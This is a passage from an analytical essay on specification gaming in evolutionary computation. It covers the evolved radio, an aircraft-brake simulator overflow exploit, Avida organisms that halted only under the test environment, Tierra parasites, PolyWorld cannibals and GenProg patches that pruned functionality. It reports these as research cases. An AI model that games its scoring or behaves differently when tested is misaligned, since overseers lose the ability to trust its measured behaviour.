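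Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, and evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward any output signal, even noise, and to add a bonus for the right frequency:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the signal, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds, and k a constant. The bonus is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. At 60 Hz or below, the score was simply a. Layzell set this limit to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz, so he had foreseen that the equipment might register a signal from the surroundings as oscillation.

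Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on the oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. According to Bird and Layzell, these circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an extremely high impedance. Many of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a hand came near. Bird and Layzell do not report a test with the PCs switched off, so the radio explanation is plausible but not fully demonstrated.

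Even circuits that really oscillated could depend on objects in the room. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. They probably depended on a charge left behind during loading. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed when Layzell disconnected it.

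Bird and Layzell were more interested in how new senses evolve than in oscillators. As a comparison, they cited a bone that once supported the gills of fish, later propped up the jaw and eventually became part of the mammalian ear. They argued that a simulation could not in practice produce such a new sense, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which features of the world can affect a sensor. A simulated circuit could not pick up a PC's radio waves unless somebody had included radio waves in the simulation. The circuit on the motherboard could pick them up because its parts were in a real room, had no fixed roles and responded to many kinds of disturbance.

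They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sense in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated an apparatus in which an electric current grew threads of iron between electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate. He trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day by supplying more current when the threads behaved as he wanted. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird and colleagues, 2003) later presented Pask's device and the evolved radio as examples for people who wanted to build interactive artworks capable of new behaviour.

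### Gaming a score or depending on the test

A candidate games a score if it scores well without doing the intended task during the test. If it does the task during the test but does it badly elsewhere, it has failed to generalise. Sims's tall creatures gamed their score, since they never walked. Thompson's final circuit did distinguish the tones, and its weaknesses appeared only when he changed the temperature or moved the circuit, so it failed to generalise.

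*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, reports that oscillators evolved on FPGAs met their fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic of the target frequency. Aliasing happens when an instrument takes readings too rarely to follow a fast wave. At 1,000 readings a second, for example, a wave of 1,100 cycles a second gives the same readings as one of 100, because it completes one extra cycle between readings. The Bell Labs circuits apparently ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which the test recorded as the target. Their frequencies also changed with the temperature and the chip. Layzell had guarded against aliasing by measuring frequency with a dedicated converter, but it could not distinguish waves that originated in the circuit from those that did not.

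The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved has a similar double fault. They scored it by the number of pulses in one second, which doesn't measure their spacing, and it reached the target with unevenly spaced pulses. They suggested that a one-second test might be too short to enforce a regular rhythm.

| Circuit | During the test | Under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | Distinguished the tones | Less reliable when hot, cold or moved |
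| Layzell's oscillators that needed the soldering iron | Oscillated | Stopped when somebody unplugged the iron |
| Evolved radio | Amplified an outside signal | No test reported with the PCs off |
| Bell Labs oscillators | Ran at a multiple of the target frequency | Frequency changed with temperature and chip |
| Oscillator of Whitley and colleagues | Produced the right number of uneven pulses | Silent or at another frequency on other chips |

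The two faults call for different remedies. The tone detector needed a wider range of tests. Thompson's formula was adequate, and a better one would not have kept the circuit steady in the cold. Testing the evolved radio on ten motherboards would have helped little if each stood next to a PC, because the formula would still have rewarded amplified noise. Moving one board to a room without PCs might have exposed the problem, though, so changing the conditions can sometimes reveal a gamed score.

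Thompson set out to see what evolution could do with the physics of a particular piece of silicon, and the tone detector did what he asked. There is still a case for calling it gaming. If the training environment is part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues hold, then a test on one corner of one chip leaves out a requirement that any manufacturer would have, that the circuit also work on other chips.

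Thompson presented his results as discoveries, as did Bird and Layzell. Writers on AI safety, including Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei and his colleagues, later cited these circuits as warnings. Thompson told Taubes that his circuit was "flabbergastingly efficient" and that a human designer working without a clock would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) argued that designers using conventional methods never consider most possible electronic circuits.

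Thompson called excessive dependence on the exact test conditions the "outstanding problem" with leaving evolution unconstrained. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of evolution "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". Sims had warned just as broadly about bugs in simulated physics, but he wanted to remove the bugs, while Bird and Layzell still favoured unconstrained evolution. They wrote that constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would also give up the possible advantages of unconventional design, including the construction of new sensors.

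## Engineering models that left something out: aircraft brakes, carbon atoms and lenses

Bird and Layzell could leave evolution unconstrained because they wanted to see what it would produce. An engineer who needs a usable brake or lens has to specify the constraints, often with a simulator or formula borrowed from specialists. Such a model can be accurate for every case the specialists have tried and still give nonsensical results for one they would never think to try.

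Robert Feldt ran into this problem in the late 1990s at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He wanted many different programs for the same job, and chose the control of an aircraft brake as his test case.

### Eighty programs to stop an aircraft

Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, so that the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs, but programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, proposed evolving the versions instead, and varying the evolutionary algorithm's settings to make them differ.

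His programs had to stop aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks on to a cable connected to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the pressure of the brakes on the drums. Each evolved program ran once for every 10 metres of cable. It received the length already paid out and measurements such as the drum's speed of rotation, and returned the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and landed at 30 to 100 metres per second. Feldt took most of the requirements from a US Air Force document:

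| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 335 metres, and as close as possible to a shorter target distance |
| Force on the cable or tape | 360 kilonewtons (kN) |
| Deceleration of the pilot | 2.8 g, or 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | The structural limit for an aircraft of that mass and speed |

These requirements conflict, because gentle braking protects the pilot and the hook but uses more runway. An aircraft landing at 100 metres per second needs an average deceleration of at least 1.5 g to stop within 335 metres. Feldt allowed aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of energy, and stopping an aircraft with that much energy in the same distance takes an average force of about 263 kN.

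Feldt scored the programs by penalties, so a perfect program would score zero. A simulator calculated each landing in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. If the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80 per cent of the maximum penalty for overrunning, plus up to the remaining 20 per cent depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving. Feldt added the second part so that selection would favour a program that had nearly stopped the aircraft over one that had hardly braked. He set similar penalties for the three other limits and added up all the penalties over 25 landings. Each run had 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations, and he kept the best program from each of 80 runs.

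### A perfect score from a faulty simulator

Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations to evolve. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once and seemed to stop even heavy bombers efficiently. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

In their account, the fault was an overflow in the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. A computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits, and some kinds of number start again from zero when they pass the largest value that fits, like the odometer of an old car. With 16 bits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535. If a simulator stored the force on the cable in this way, in kilonewtons, it would score four landings as follows:

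| True force (kN) | Stored force (kN) | Above the 360 kN limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | No |
| 400 | 400 | Yes |
| 65,535 | 65,535 | Yes |
| 65,536 | 0 | No |

A force of 65,536 kN would slow a 10-tonne aircraft at about 670 g, which no aircraft or pilot could survive. The simulator would record that force as zero, so the program would incur no penalty.

Feldt's own earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), describes a different fault. Feldt wrote that the programs had returned "not-a-number", or NaN, a special value that computers use for the result of a meaningless calculation such as zero divided by zero. When a program returned NaN at a particular point in the simulation, the simulated system reached its goal without using any energy.

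He did not print the faulty code, but the way computers compare numbers suggests how this could happen. A test of whether NaN is greater than some number is always false. Suppose a simulator continues the landing for as long as the speed is greater than 0, and adds a penalty if the force is greater than 360. Once NaN has spread to both quantities, both tests are false, so the landing ends as if the aircraft had stopped, and the simulator adds no penalty.

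The 2002 version fits the original paper better. Feldt's programs used floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. In Java, the language he used, these overflow to "infinity" instead of wrapping round to zero. The NaN version also explains why the aircraft seemed to stop, since with no braking force it would have run off the end of the runway and earned the overrun penalty. The two stories may still have a common origin, because subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, so an enormous number could have led to the NaN.

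The 2018 account also moves the brake from a runway to an aircraft carrier. In both accounts, useless controllers received excellent scores because of a simulator fault. But Feldt co-authored the 2018 collection, so even a first-hand contributor's story could differ in technical details from what he had written 16 years earlier.

The exploit worked so well that the whole population soon used it, which helped Feldt find the cause. He followed one simulated landing step by step and easily spotted the fault. After correcting it, he checked the rest of the simulator for similar errors and started the experiment again. In the published results, the 80 final programs, each tested on 10,000 landings, broke at least one limit on 13 per cent of landings on average. The best program failed on 3.9 per cent and the worst on 36 per cent.

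Feldt blamed the simulator, which did not handle exceptional values correctly. His department had already used it in other research, and he had a version converted from C to Java. A human programmer would be unlikely to make a brake controller return NaN on purpose, so ordinary use might never have revealed the fault.

Feldt's 1998 description of the experiment mentions none of this. He did warn that the software used to evaluate the programs must be free of errors, and called it "a single point of failure". This was a serious weakness for his project, because 80 programs evolved on the same simulator could all exploit the same fault, which would make a majority vote among them worthless. By 2002 Feldt was writing openly about the fault, and noted that other researchers had similar experiences but few reported them in their final papers. He quoted Peter Bentley, an evolutionary computation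 researcher at University College London, who had recently written of such loopholes that "the bugs are never reported in any publication".

### From breeding programs to testing them

In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), Feldt then looked for ways to use what evolved programs could reveal, starting from the requirements. He increased the number of evolved controllers to 400, tested each on the same 10,000 landings, and mapped the proportion of controllers that failed at each combination of mass and speed.

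The failures fell into three main areas. With light, fast aircraft, the programs often exceeded the pilot's limit of 2.8 g, though usually only slightly. With heavy, fast ones, they put too much force on the hook or ran out of runway. The third area, between these two, was a series of separate clusters where the hook force was too high. Feldt traced these to the requirements document, which gave the permitted hook force only for certain combinations of mass and speed, and the clusters lay just below those points.

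He suggested taking such findings back to the client before anybody wrote the real software. The client might prefer a smooth formula to a hook limit that changed abruptly from point to point, and could say whether light aircraft would ever land that fast. None of the 400 programs had broken the cable limit, so a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Some programs protected the pilot better but allowed more overruns, and others did the opposite, which suggested that the client would have to decide which mattered more.

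Feldt saw a basic objection to this method. The map shows which landings are difficult for evolved programs, so it helps a software project only if human programmers would find the same landings difficult. His evolved controllers had no memory, for example, and controllers with a memory might have failed on different landings. The method also needs a simulator, which a new project often does not have.

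Sims's creatures had exposed bugs in his physics simulator by accident. Feldt built directly on this in his 2002 workbench, a tool designed to expose faults in software in general. It evolved tests for a program and favoured those that showed something new about the program's behaviour. Each test was made of small pieces of code that could connect to one another. In a test of a function that finds the largest number in a list, for example, one piece would choose the length of the list, another would supply numbers, a third would build the list and a fourth would call the function.

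The tool showed the developer each interesting test and what the program had done. The developer decided whether the test was valid and whether the behaviour was correct, and approved examples became part of the program's specification. For instance, an empty list has no largest number, so a developer who had never thought about empty lists would have to decide what the function should do with one. Feldt (2002) reported in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, that a prototype had found faults in both a piece of software and its specification, though he had tried it only on small problems.

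Lehman and colleagues write that others later recognised Feldt's papers as important early work in search-based software engineering, which uses search methods such as evolution for tasks like generating tests and repairing programs. His thesis describes several groups that had already used genetic algorithms to generate test data, including one led by Nigel Tracey that looked for inputs that would make a safety-critical system raise an error. Feldt's route was unusual because he came to testing after an evolved program had exposed a fault he wasn't looking for.

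### Carbon atoms in one place

According to Lehman and colleagues, William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the fitness function rewarded arrangements that had low energy under this model. The search produced arrangements with very low energy, but all their atoms were at the same point in space.

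The account does not give the physicists' formula. A type of formula that chemists often use for pairs of atoms, known as the Buckingham potential, shows how a respectable model can go wrong in this way. In simplified units, with r as the distance between two atoms, one version is

E(r) = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶

The first term stands for repulsion and the second for attraction. The energy at various distances is:

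| Distance r | Energy E |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 275 |
| 0.3 | 1,704 |
| 0.2 | −16,485 |
| 0.1 | −1,950,979 |

The formula is realistic at ordinary distances. The atoms are most stable at a distance of 1, and pushing them closer takes a great deal of energy. Below about 0.25, however, the attraction term grows faster than the repulsion term, and the energy drops without limit. Atoms that start in a realistic arrangement and are left to settle will never cross the energy barrier at 0.3. An evolutionary algorithm can move an atom across it in a single mutation, and any arrangement on the wrong side then scores better than every real molecule.

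The two sides blamed each other. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point, and Punch's team ran the search again. It again found excellent scores, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

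Punch's team had the better argument about the cause, since the algorithm's only information about physics was the energy the model returned. But the physicists had reason to be annoyed, because their model worked for the arrangements they cared about and the search kept leaving that range. Punch's team could perhaps have limited the search to plausible distances, though they would have needed the physicists to tell them what was plausible. The story is one side's recollection, with no date and none of the physicists named, so it is weak evidence for who said what.

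### A lens and a pile of rocks

In the carbon case, the model produced a physically incorrect result. A design can also meet every stated requirement, reveal no error in the physics, and still be useless. Christian Gagné and colleagues at Université Laval in Quebec evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. Lehman and colleagues report that one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

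The design obeyed the formal specification, which evidently did not rule out such a lens. If a score depends only on image quality, an extra metre of glass does not lower it. A cylinder of ordinary glass 20 metres long would weigh almost 400 kg even if it were only 10 centimetres across. Lehman and colleagues call the carbon problem "similarly under-constrained", which attributes both results to the way people had stated the problem. They do not describe any argument about whose fault this was.

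Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues had a similar result in geophysics and published it at the time. They were trying to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their fitness function, a standard criterion in the field, was based on how well the recorded waves lined up after correcting for their different paths through the rock. Evolution produced very high scores, and the researchers were delighted until an expert saw the layouts. These were chaotic piles of many-sided blocks that, in the words of the original paper, could not seem a solution to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

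Echoes alone may not reveal how the rock is layered. In a simplified example, sound travels straight down through a kilometre of rock at 2 km per second and then through another kilometre at 4 km per second, which takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 seconds. Swapping the two layers, or cutting both into 50 slices and shuffling them, doesn't change the total. Echoes from the boundaries between layers, and recordings made further away, would rule out many of these arrangements, but a score based on only part of the evidence may not. A geologist would reject the shuffled slices immediately because rock rarely forms that way.

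Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) titled the paper *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, which leaves little doubt that they held the fitness function responsible. Sims had written about debugging a simulated world, and this title applies the same idea to the score itself. It appeared 19 years before Schoenauer contributed the story to the 2018 collection, so it is much better evidence of what researchers understood in the 1990s than the carbon story is.

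Lehman and colleagues conclude from the carbon, lens and seismic cases that experts leave some of their knowledge out of the fitness function because the solutions it would exclude seem too ridiculous to mention. A lens designer working with another lens designer doesn't normally need a rule against 20-metre lenses. They add that the unacceptable results can be useful because they make people discuss and write down what they had taken for granted.

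Feldt had reached a similar view about software by 2002. His thesis points out that when a program violates its specification, the mistake may be in either one. He traced software faults to developers who misunderstood the world or had too little information, and he wanted tools that would show them the gaps in their understanding. With his workbench, a developer judged one concrete example at a time, much as the seismic expert had done when shown the rocks. The developer did not have to list every assumption in advance, which the physicists had failed to do even at their second attempt.

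## Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested: Avida, Tierra and PolyWorld

Charles Ofria, director of the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, used self-copying programs to study evolution. One of his experiments depended on a population that kept mutating but never got faster at copying itself. The programs got faster anyway, even though every mutant had passed a test meant to remove any that copied themselves faster than their parents.

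### How Avida's organisms earn processor time

Ofria's Avida software runs a population of digital organisms, each a string of commands. Linköping University's *Digital evolution* describes a virtual grid with limited space, where occasional copying errors change the offspring. Selection favours fast copying, as in other open-ended systems.

Experimenters can add rewards of their own. In the late 1990s the physicist Chris Adami, Ofria's former adviser at Caltech, gave numbers to simple organisms and sped up the reproduction of any that did something useful with them, as Zimmer (2005) reported in the science magazine *Discover*. An organism earned a small bonus for reading a number and producing an identical output, a larger one for reading two numbers, and a still larger one for adding them. Within six months the organisms could add reliably. Adami understood some of their methods, but others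 seemed to him "completely insane".

A later experiment used a harder task called "equals", in which organisms had to mark the positions where two binary numbers have the same digit. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The Avida team offered small rewards for simple operations and larger ones for complex operations, and ran 50 populations for 16,000 generations each. Organisms that could do the task evolved in 23 of them. When the team took away the rewards for simpler operations, no organisms evolved that could do it.

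An Avida organism can copy itself faster by doing more of the rewarded tasks. Ofria wanted to block this kind of improvement.

### A test for every mutant

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with frequent mutation, when the fastest copier does not always win. For example, an organism that makes ten copies in an hour but loses seven to mutations would have three working offspring, while a slower one that makes six and loses two would have four. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), a *Nature* paper he worked on, tested this idea with 40 pairs of populations. It confirmed that selection favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate. Wilke, another of the researchers, described this in a Caltech article as a trade-off between speed and robustness to mutation.

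In an ordinary Avida population, robustness and copying speed can improve at the same time. If the organisms are doing better after a thousand generations, the experimenter cannot easily tell how much each contributed. Ofria tried to hold copying speed constant so that he could study robustness alone.

Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account of what he did. Avida paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it; otherwise, it stayed in the population. Deleting every improvement should have kept the replication rate from rising, but the rate began to climb after staying level at first.

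Ofria eventually realised that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, whereas the inputs in the main population were random. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. The test measured no replication, so Avida kept them. When they received other numbers in the main population, they did their tasks and copied themselves quickly.

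Lehman and colleagues do not explain the delay before the climb, but Ofria's rule may explain it. A mutation that made an organism halt on the test's numbers would do it almost no harm in the population, where those numbers rarely came up, and the test would not remove the mutant. Its descendants could then acquire faster ways to replicate that the test would never detect. The rule may even have protected the halting response. If Avida measured parent and mutant in the same test, a mutant that lost the response would replicate there when its parent had not, so Avida would class it as faster and delete it.

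### Random inputs and part-time work

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but the replication rate still rose. The organisms now did the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

A program can behave this way without its own source of randomness, as long as its inputs are random. For example, it might do a task only when its first input is odd. If the test happens to supply an even number, the organism looks no faster than its parent and stays in the population, where odd numbers will later speed it up.

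A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Ofria's work, shows why part-time work pays. Suppose an organism does a rewarded task with probability p. Avida deletes the organism if it does the task during the test, so it survives with probability 1 − p. If it survives, its gain in the population is proportional to p. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p)

An organism gains nothing if it never does the task, and it cannot survive the test if it always does. Its expected gain is highest when it does the task half the time, which is also the rate in the example Lehman and colleagues use.

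Repeating the test would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. If Avida tested each mutant k times and deleted it after any fast result, a mutant that ran fast with probability p would have an expected gain of p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1).

| Probability of doing the task | Expected gain, one test | Expected gain, nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.039 |
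| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With nine tests, an organism does best by performing the task one time in ten, and its expected gain is less than a sixth of what it was with one test. But no finite number of tests reduces the gain to zero. The model also leaves out inheritance. Avida tested only mutants, so an organism's exact copies kept the gain without being tested again, which would favour a higher p than the formula gives.

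Thompson had proposed testing circuits under a wider range of conditions to prevent them from working in the test but failing elsewhere. Ofria had the reverse problem, with organisms that did badly in the test and well elsewhere. Varying the test conditions only partly solved it, because a mutant needed to look slow just once to pass.

Ofria eventually tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked, probably because the rate he was now measuring also determined how many descendants an organism left. An organism could keep its measured rate down only by copying itself more slowly, which was what Ofria had wanted.

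### The first printed account

Zimmer's article, which seems to be the earliest published account of the story, appeared in 2005, 13 years before the 2018 collection. The copy on his website is dated 19 May 2005, but the article was the cover story of the February issue, as he mentioned in a blog post on 8 January, *Aliens Invade East Lansing* (Zimmer, 2005). He wrote that the experiment had taken place "not long ago", so his report was probably written soon after it, although it is a journalist's summary of an interview and not a laboratory record.

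The two accounts differ on what the organisms did when they received the test inputs. They "stopped processing numbers" in the 2005 account and stopped replicating altogether in the 2018 one. The first response would have been enough to pass the test, since an organism that performs no tasks earns no bonus and so looks no faster than its parent.

Zimmer's article also stops after the discovery of the fixed inputs, so the evidence for the random inputs, the part-time work and the tracking of lineages comes from the 2018 account. Ofria told Zimmer that he could control anything he wanted in Avida, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". He may have found the final fix after the interview, or left it out because the story was better without it.

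Ofria concluded in 2005 that "life will always find a way". Zimmer introduced the experiment by comparing it to the way bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Both men were talking about how hard it is to hold back evolution, and neither drew a conclusion about tests or measures in general. Ofria also thought that harmful computer viruses would eventually evolve as his organisms did, and that it was better to study such programs before that happened.

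### Why "playing dead" implies no intention

Ofria told Zimmer, "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" This memorable phrase suggests that the organisms had a plan, but the experiment's results can be explained without one. An Avida organism recognises a number only in the sense that its commands produce a different result for that number than for others.

Two mutants might both acquire a faster way of copying themselves. Mutant A uses it whatever the input, but a quirk in mutant B's code makes it halt on the numbers used in the test. Avida deletes A and keeps B. B contains no information about Ofria, the purpose of the test or the fate of A, and it would have had the same quirk without the test. After many rounds the population consists of B's descendants, because the rule deleted every improvement that the test could detect and left the others.

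Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution lacks the foresight and intention of human creativity. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic, for example, did not plan to resist it. Writers on AI safety later used the Avida story as an analogy for deception, but deception in the ordinary sense involves intention, which these organisms could not have had.

### Tierra's parasites

Ofria's organisms frustrated him because he wanted a specific outcome. Thomas Ray, who later bred virtual creatures by eye, deliberately chose no outcome when he created Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs. Ray introduced Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), where he dismissed simulations with pre-defined genes and fitness functions as "dead ended, not alive". He expected freely evolving creatures to find ways of exploiting one another that people would never think of.

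Ray, then a biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He put it into a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. Each creature received a small slice of processor time in turn. When the soup was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began killing creatures, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Tierra also changed bits at random, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents.

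Two features of this world made parasites possible. A creature could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run code belonging to others. It also found code by searching the nearby soup for a matching pattern, not by going to a fixed address. The original program marked its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying code with 1100.

Ray traced how one changed bit could produce a parasite. If a mutation turned the 1100 marking the start of a creature's copying code into 1110, the creature read that point as its own end. It then calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and passed on only those 45. The offspring had no copying code and could not reproduce alone. But if a complete creature was close enough, the offspring's search for copying code led to the neighbour's, which it ran to copy itself.

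The parasite did not directly harm its host, but it had only about half as much code to copy and competed better. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took Ray's laptop less than about half an hour.

Later, 79-instruction creatures evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that overcame their resistance. Next, what Ray called hyper-parasites evolved. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite.

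Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and took over the soup. Some of their descendants could reproduce only when surrounded by similar creatures, and cheaters then invaded these groups.

Ray listed parasitism and cheating among his main results. "Innovation was the surprising thing," he told the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger*. The magazine also reported that the smallest creature to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. Ray was as surprised as Ofria, but he had no reason to correct anything, because he had built Tierra to produce unplanned interactions like parasitism.

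Tom Ray built Tierra as a virtual computer partly because programs evolving in the code of real machines might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist who worked with Avida, similarly told Zimmer in 2005 that Avida's organisms could exist only in its own language. Both researchers thought seriously about containing evolved programs, but that is a separate problem from whether a measure captures what its designer wants.

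### PolyWorld's indolent cannibals

Larry Yaeger, at Apple Computer, built a world closer to ordinary biology. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, published in 1994, describes organisms that lived on a flat plane, saw their surroundings and had small neural networks for brains. They could eat, mate, fight, move and turn. Everything they did used energy, which they replaced by eating food that grew in the world or the remains of dead organisms.

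Yaeger nicknamed the types of organism that kept recurring. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and in one undemanding world they bumped into enough food and partners to survive. "Edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they found other runners to mate with and dead ones to eat.

The "indolent cannibals" hardly moved. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with, fought and killed one another, and ate the dead. Yaeger wrote only that the organisms ate each other, but retellings often say that they ate their young, who were presumably among the victims.

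The cannibals were most common in early versions of PolyWorld, in which parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring. Yaeger called this "an essentially free energy source". Suppose each newborn starts with 100 units of energy. If the parents contribute nothing, a group that kills and eats the newborn can gain up to 100 units, less the energy spent on mating and fighting. If each parent has to contribute 50 units, eating the newborn returns at most the 100 units they gave it, so the group loses the energy it spent on mating and fighting.

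Yaeger corrected the fault by making parents supply the newborn's energy. He also describes a way of monitoring the energy balance of a whole world, by plotting

(food energy in − food energy out) / (food energy in + food energy out)

which should settle at zero if the world conserves energy. After the correction, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, mostly near corners where organisms that moved poorly tended to collect.

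Yaeger concluded that the chief advantage of staying put was a ready supply of mates. Free energy was not the main reason, because similar colonies still evolved in simulations where dead organisms left no food. Free energy probably made the habit more common, since the cannibals became rare once he removed it.

### Whether gaming needs an explicit objective

PolyWorld used a fitness function only until a population could maintain its numbers through its own births. During that period, Yaeger's program awarded points for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve, and used the points to choose the parents of new organisms. After that, survival was the only criterion. The cannibals Yaeger described came from populations that had reached this later stage, so they did not depend on continuing to receive points.

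Tierra had no such starter, and *Creativity in Evolution* lists it among the systems whose creatures evolve without a predefined high-level goal. Ofria's experiment was a mixture, because his organisms competed for processor time but he also deleted the faster mutants.

Lehman and colleagues include Ofria's experiment among their cases of misspecified fitness functions. The grouping makes sense because his rule decided which organisms could reproduce, and how fast they reproduced in the test was a poor measure of how fast they reproduced in the population. It does use the term loosely, since he was trying to prevent improvement, not reward it.

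Krakovna and colleagues later defined specification gaming in terms of the literal specification of an objective. On a strict reading, PolyWorld's cannibals do not qualify, because their only specified objective was to survive, and they survived. Yaeger nevertheless expected that energy in his world should not come from nowhere, and the program failed to enforce this. The free energy is better described as a simulator exploit, like the energy that Sims's swimmers gained by twitching, though the fault in PolyWorld lay in the rules for reproduction rather than the calculation of movement.

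Tierra's parasites had no copying code of their own, so they copied themselves by running other creatures' code. Ray had deliberately allowed this and wanted to see what would follow. The parasites were therefore exploiting other creatures rather than a gap between Ray's rules and what he intended.

The same parasite could have counted as a failure if Ray had been looking for the shortest program that could copy itself unaided. If he had scored creatures by their length, the 45-instruction parasite would have beaten the original program even though it lacked the code for copying itself. He would then have had to test each creature alone in an empty soup, where the parasite could not reproduce. A program can therefore game an experiment that has no written fitness function, but only if somebody wanted a different result.

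## Programs that tampered with their tests or their credit: GenProg and Eurisko

Feldt had used evolution to find faults in software. GenProg, which researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico introduced in 2009, uses evolution to fix them. Ray ran his parasites inside a virtual computer so that they could never work on a real one, but GenProg evolves ordinary programs. Its candidates could delete files and stop other programs, and the files used to score them were on the same machine.

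### Evolving a patch

A GenProg user supplies a faulty program and two kinds of test. The program already passes the positive tests, which describe behaviour the repair should preserve. It fails the negative test, which triggers the bug. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, explained how the system then breeds variants of the program. A mutation deletes a statement, swaps two statements, or inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, each with equal probability. GenProg concentrates on statements that run during the negative test but not during the positive ones, and it never invents a new statement. Its score for a variant is

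fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

GenProg used a population of 40 variants, and each run lasted at most ten generations. It stopped as soon as one variant passed every test, then removed any changes that were unnecessary for the repair.

Their smallest example was a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the first number was 0, it printed the right answer and then looped forever. The negative test gave it 0 and 55 and expected it to print 55 and stop. A variant that always prints the second number and stops passes this test, but for 1,071 and 1,029 it prints 1,029 when the answer is 21. With five positive tests, and assuming this variant fails them all, the scores are:

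| Program | Positive tests passed | Negative test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the bug | 5 | Fails | 5 |
| Always prints the second number | 0 | Passes | 10 |
| Original with one added "exit" | 5 | Passes | 15 |

The useless program scores twice as high as the original, even though the original works for most inputs. GenProg would not report the useless program as a repair, but only because it fails positive tests.

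GenProg found a patch for each of ten C programs. Successful runs took about three minutes on average. Some of the patches removed features that no test covered. A tool for tidying source code could no longer handle one style of comment, and a game stopped loading its users' preferences. To study the effect of the tests, Weimer and his colleagues left out the one that checked a web server's handling of POST requests, which web forms use to send data. GenProg then repaired a security hole by disabling POST requests. They wrote that the technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test covers it, though they thought this was not unreasonable as a quick fix for the server.

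### Three exploits and where the stories come from

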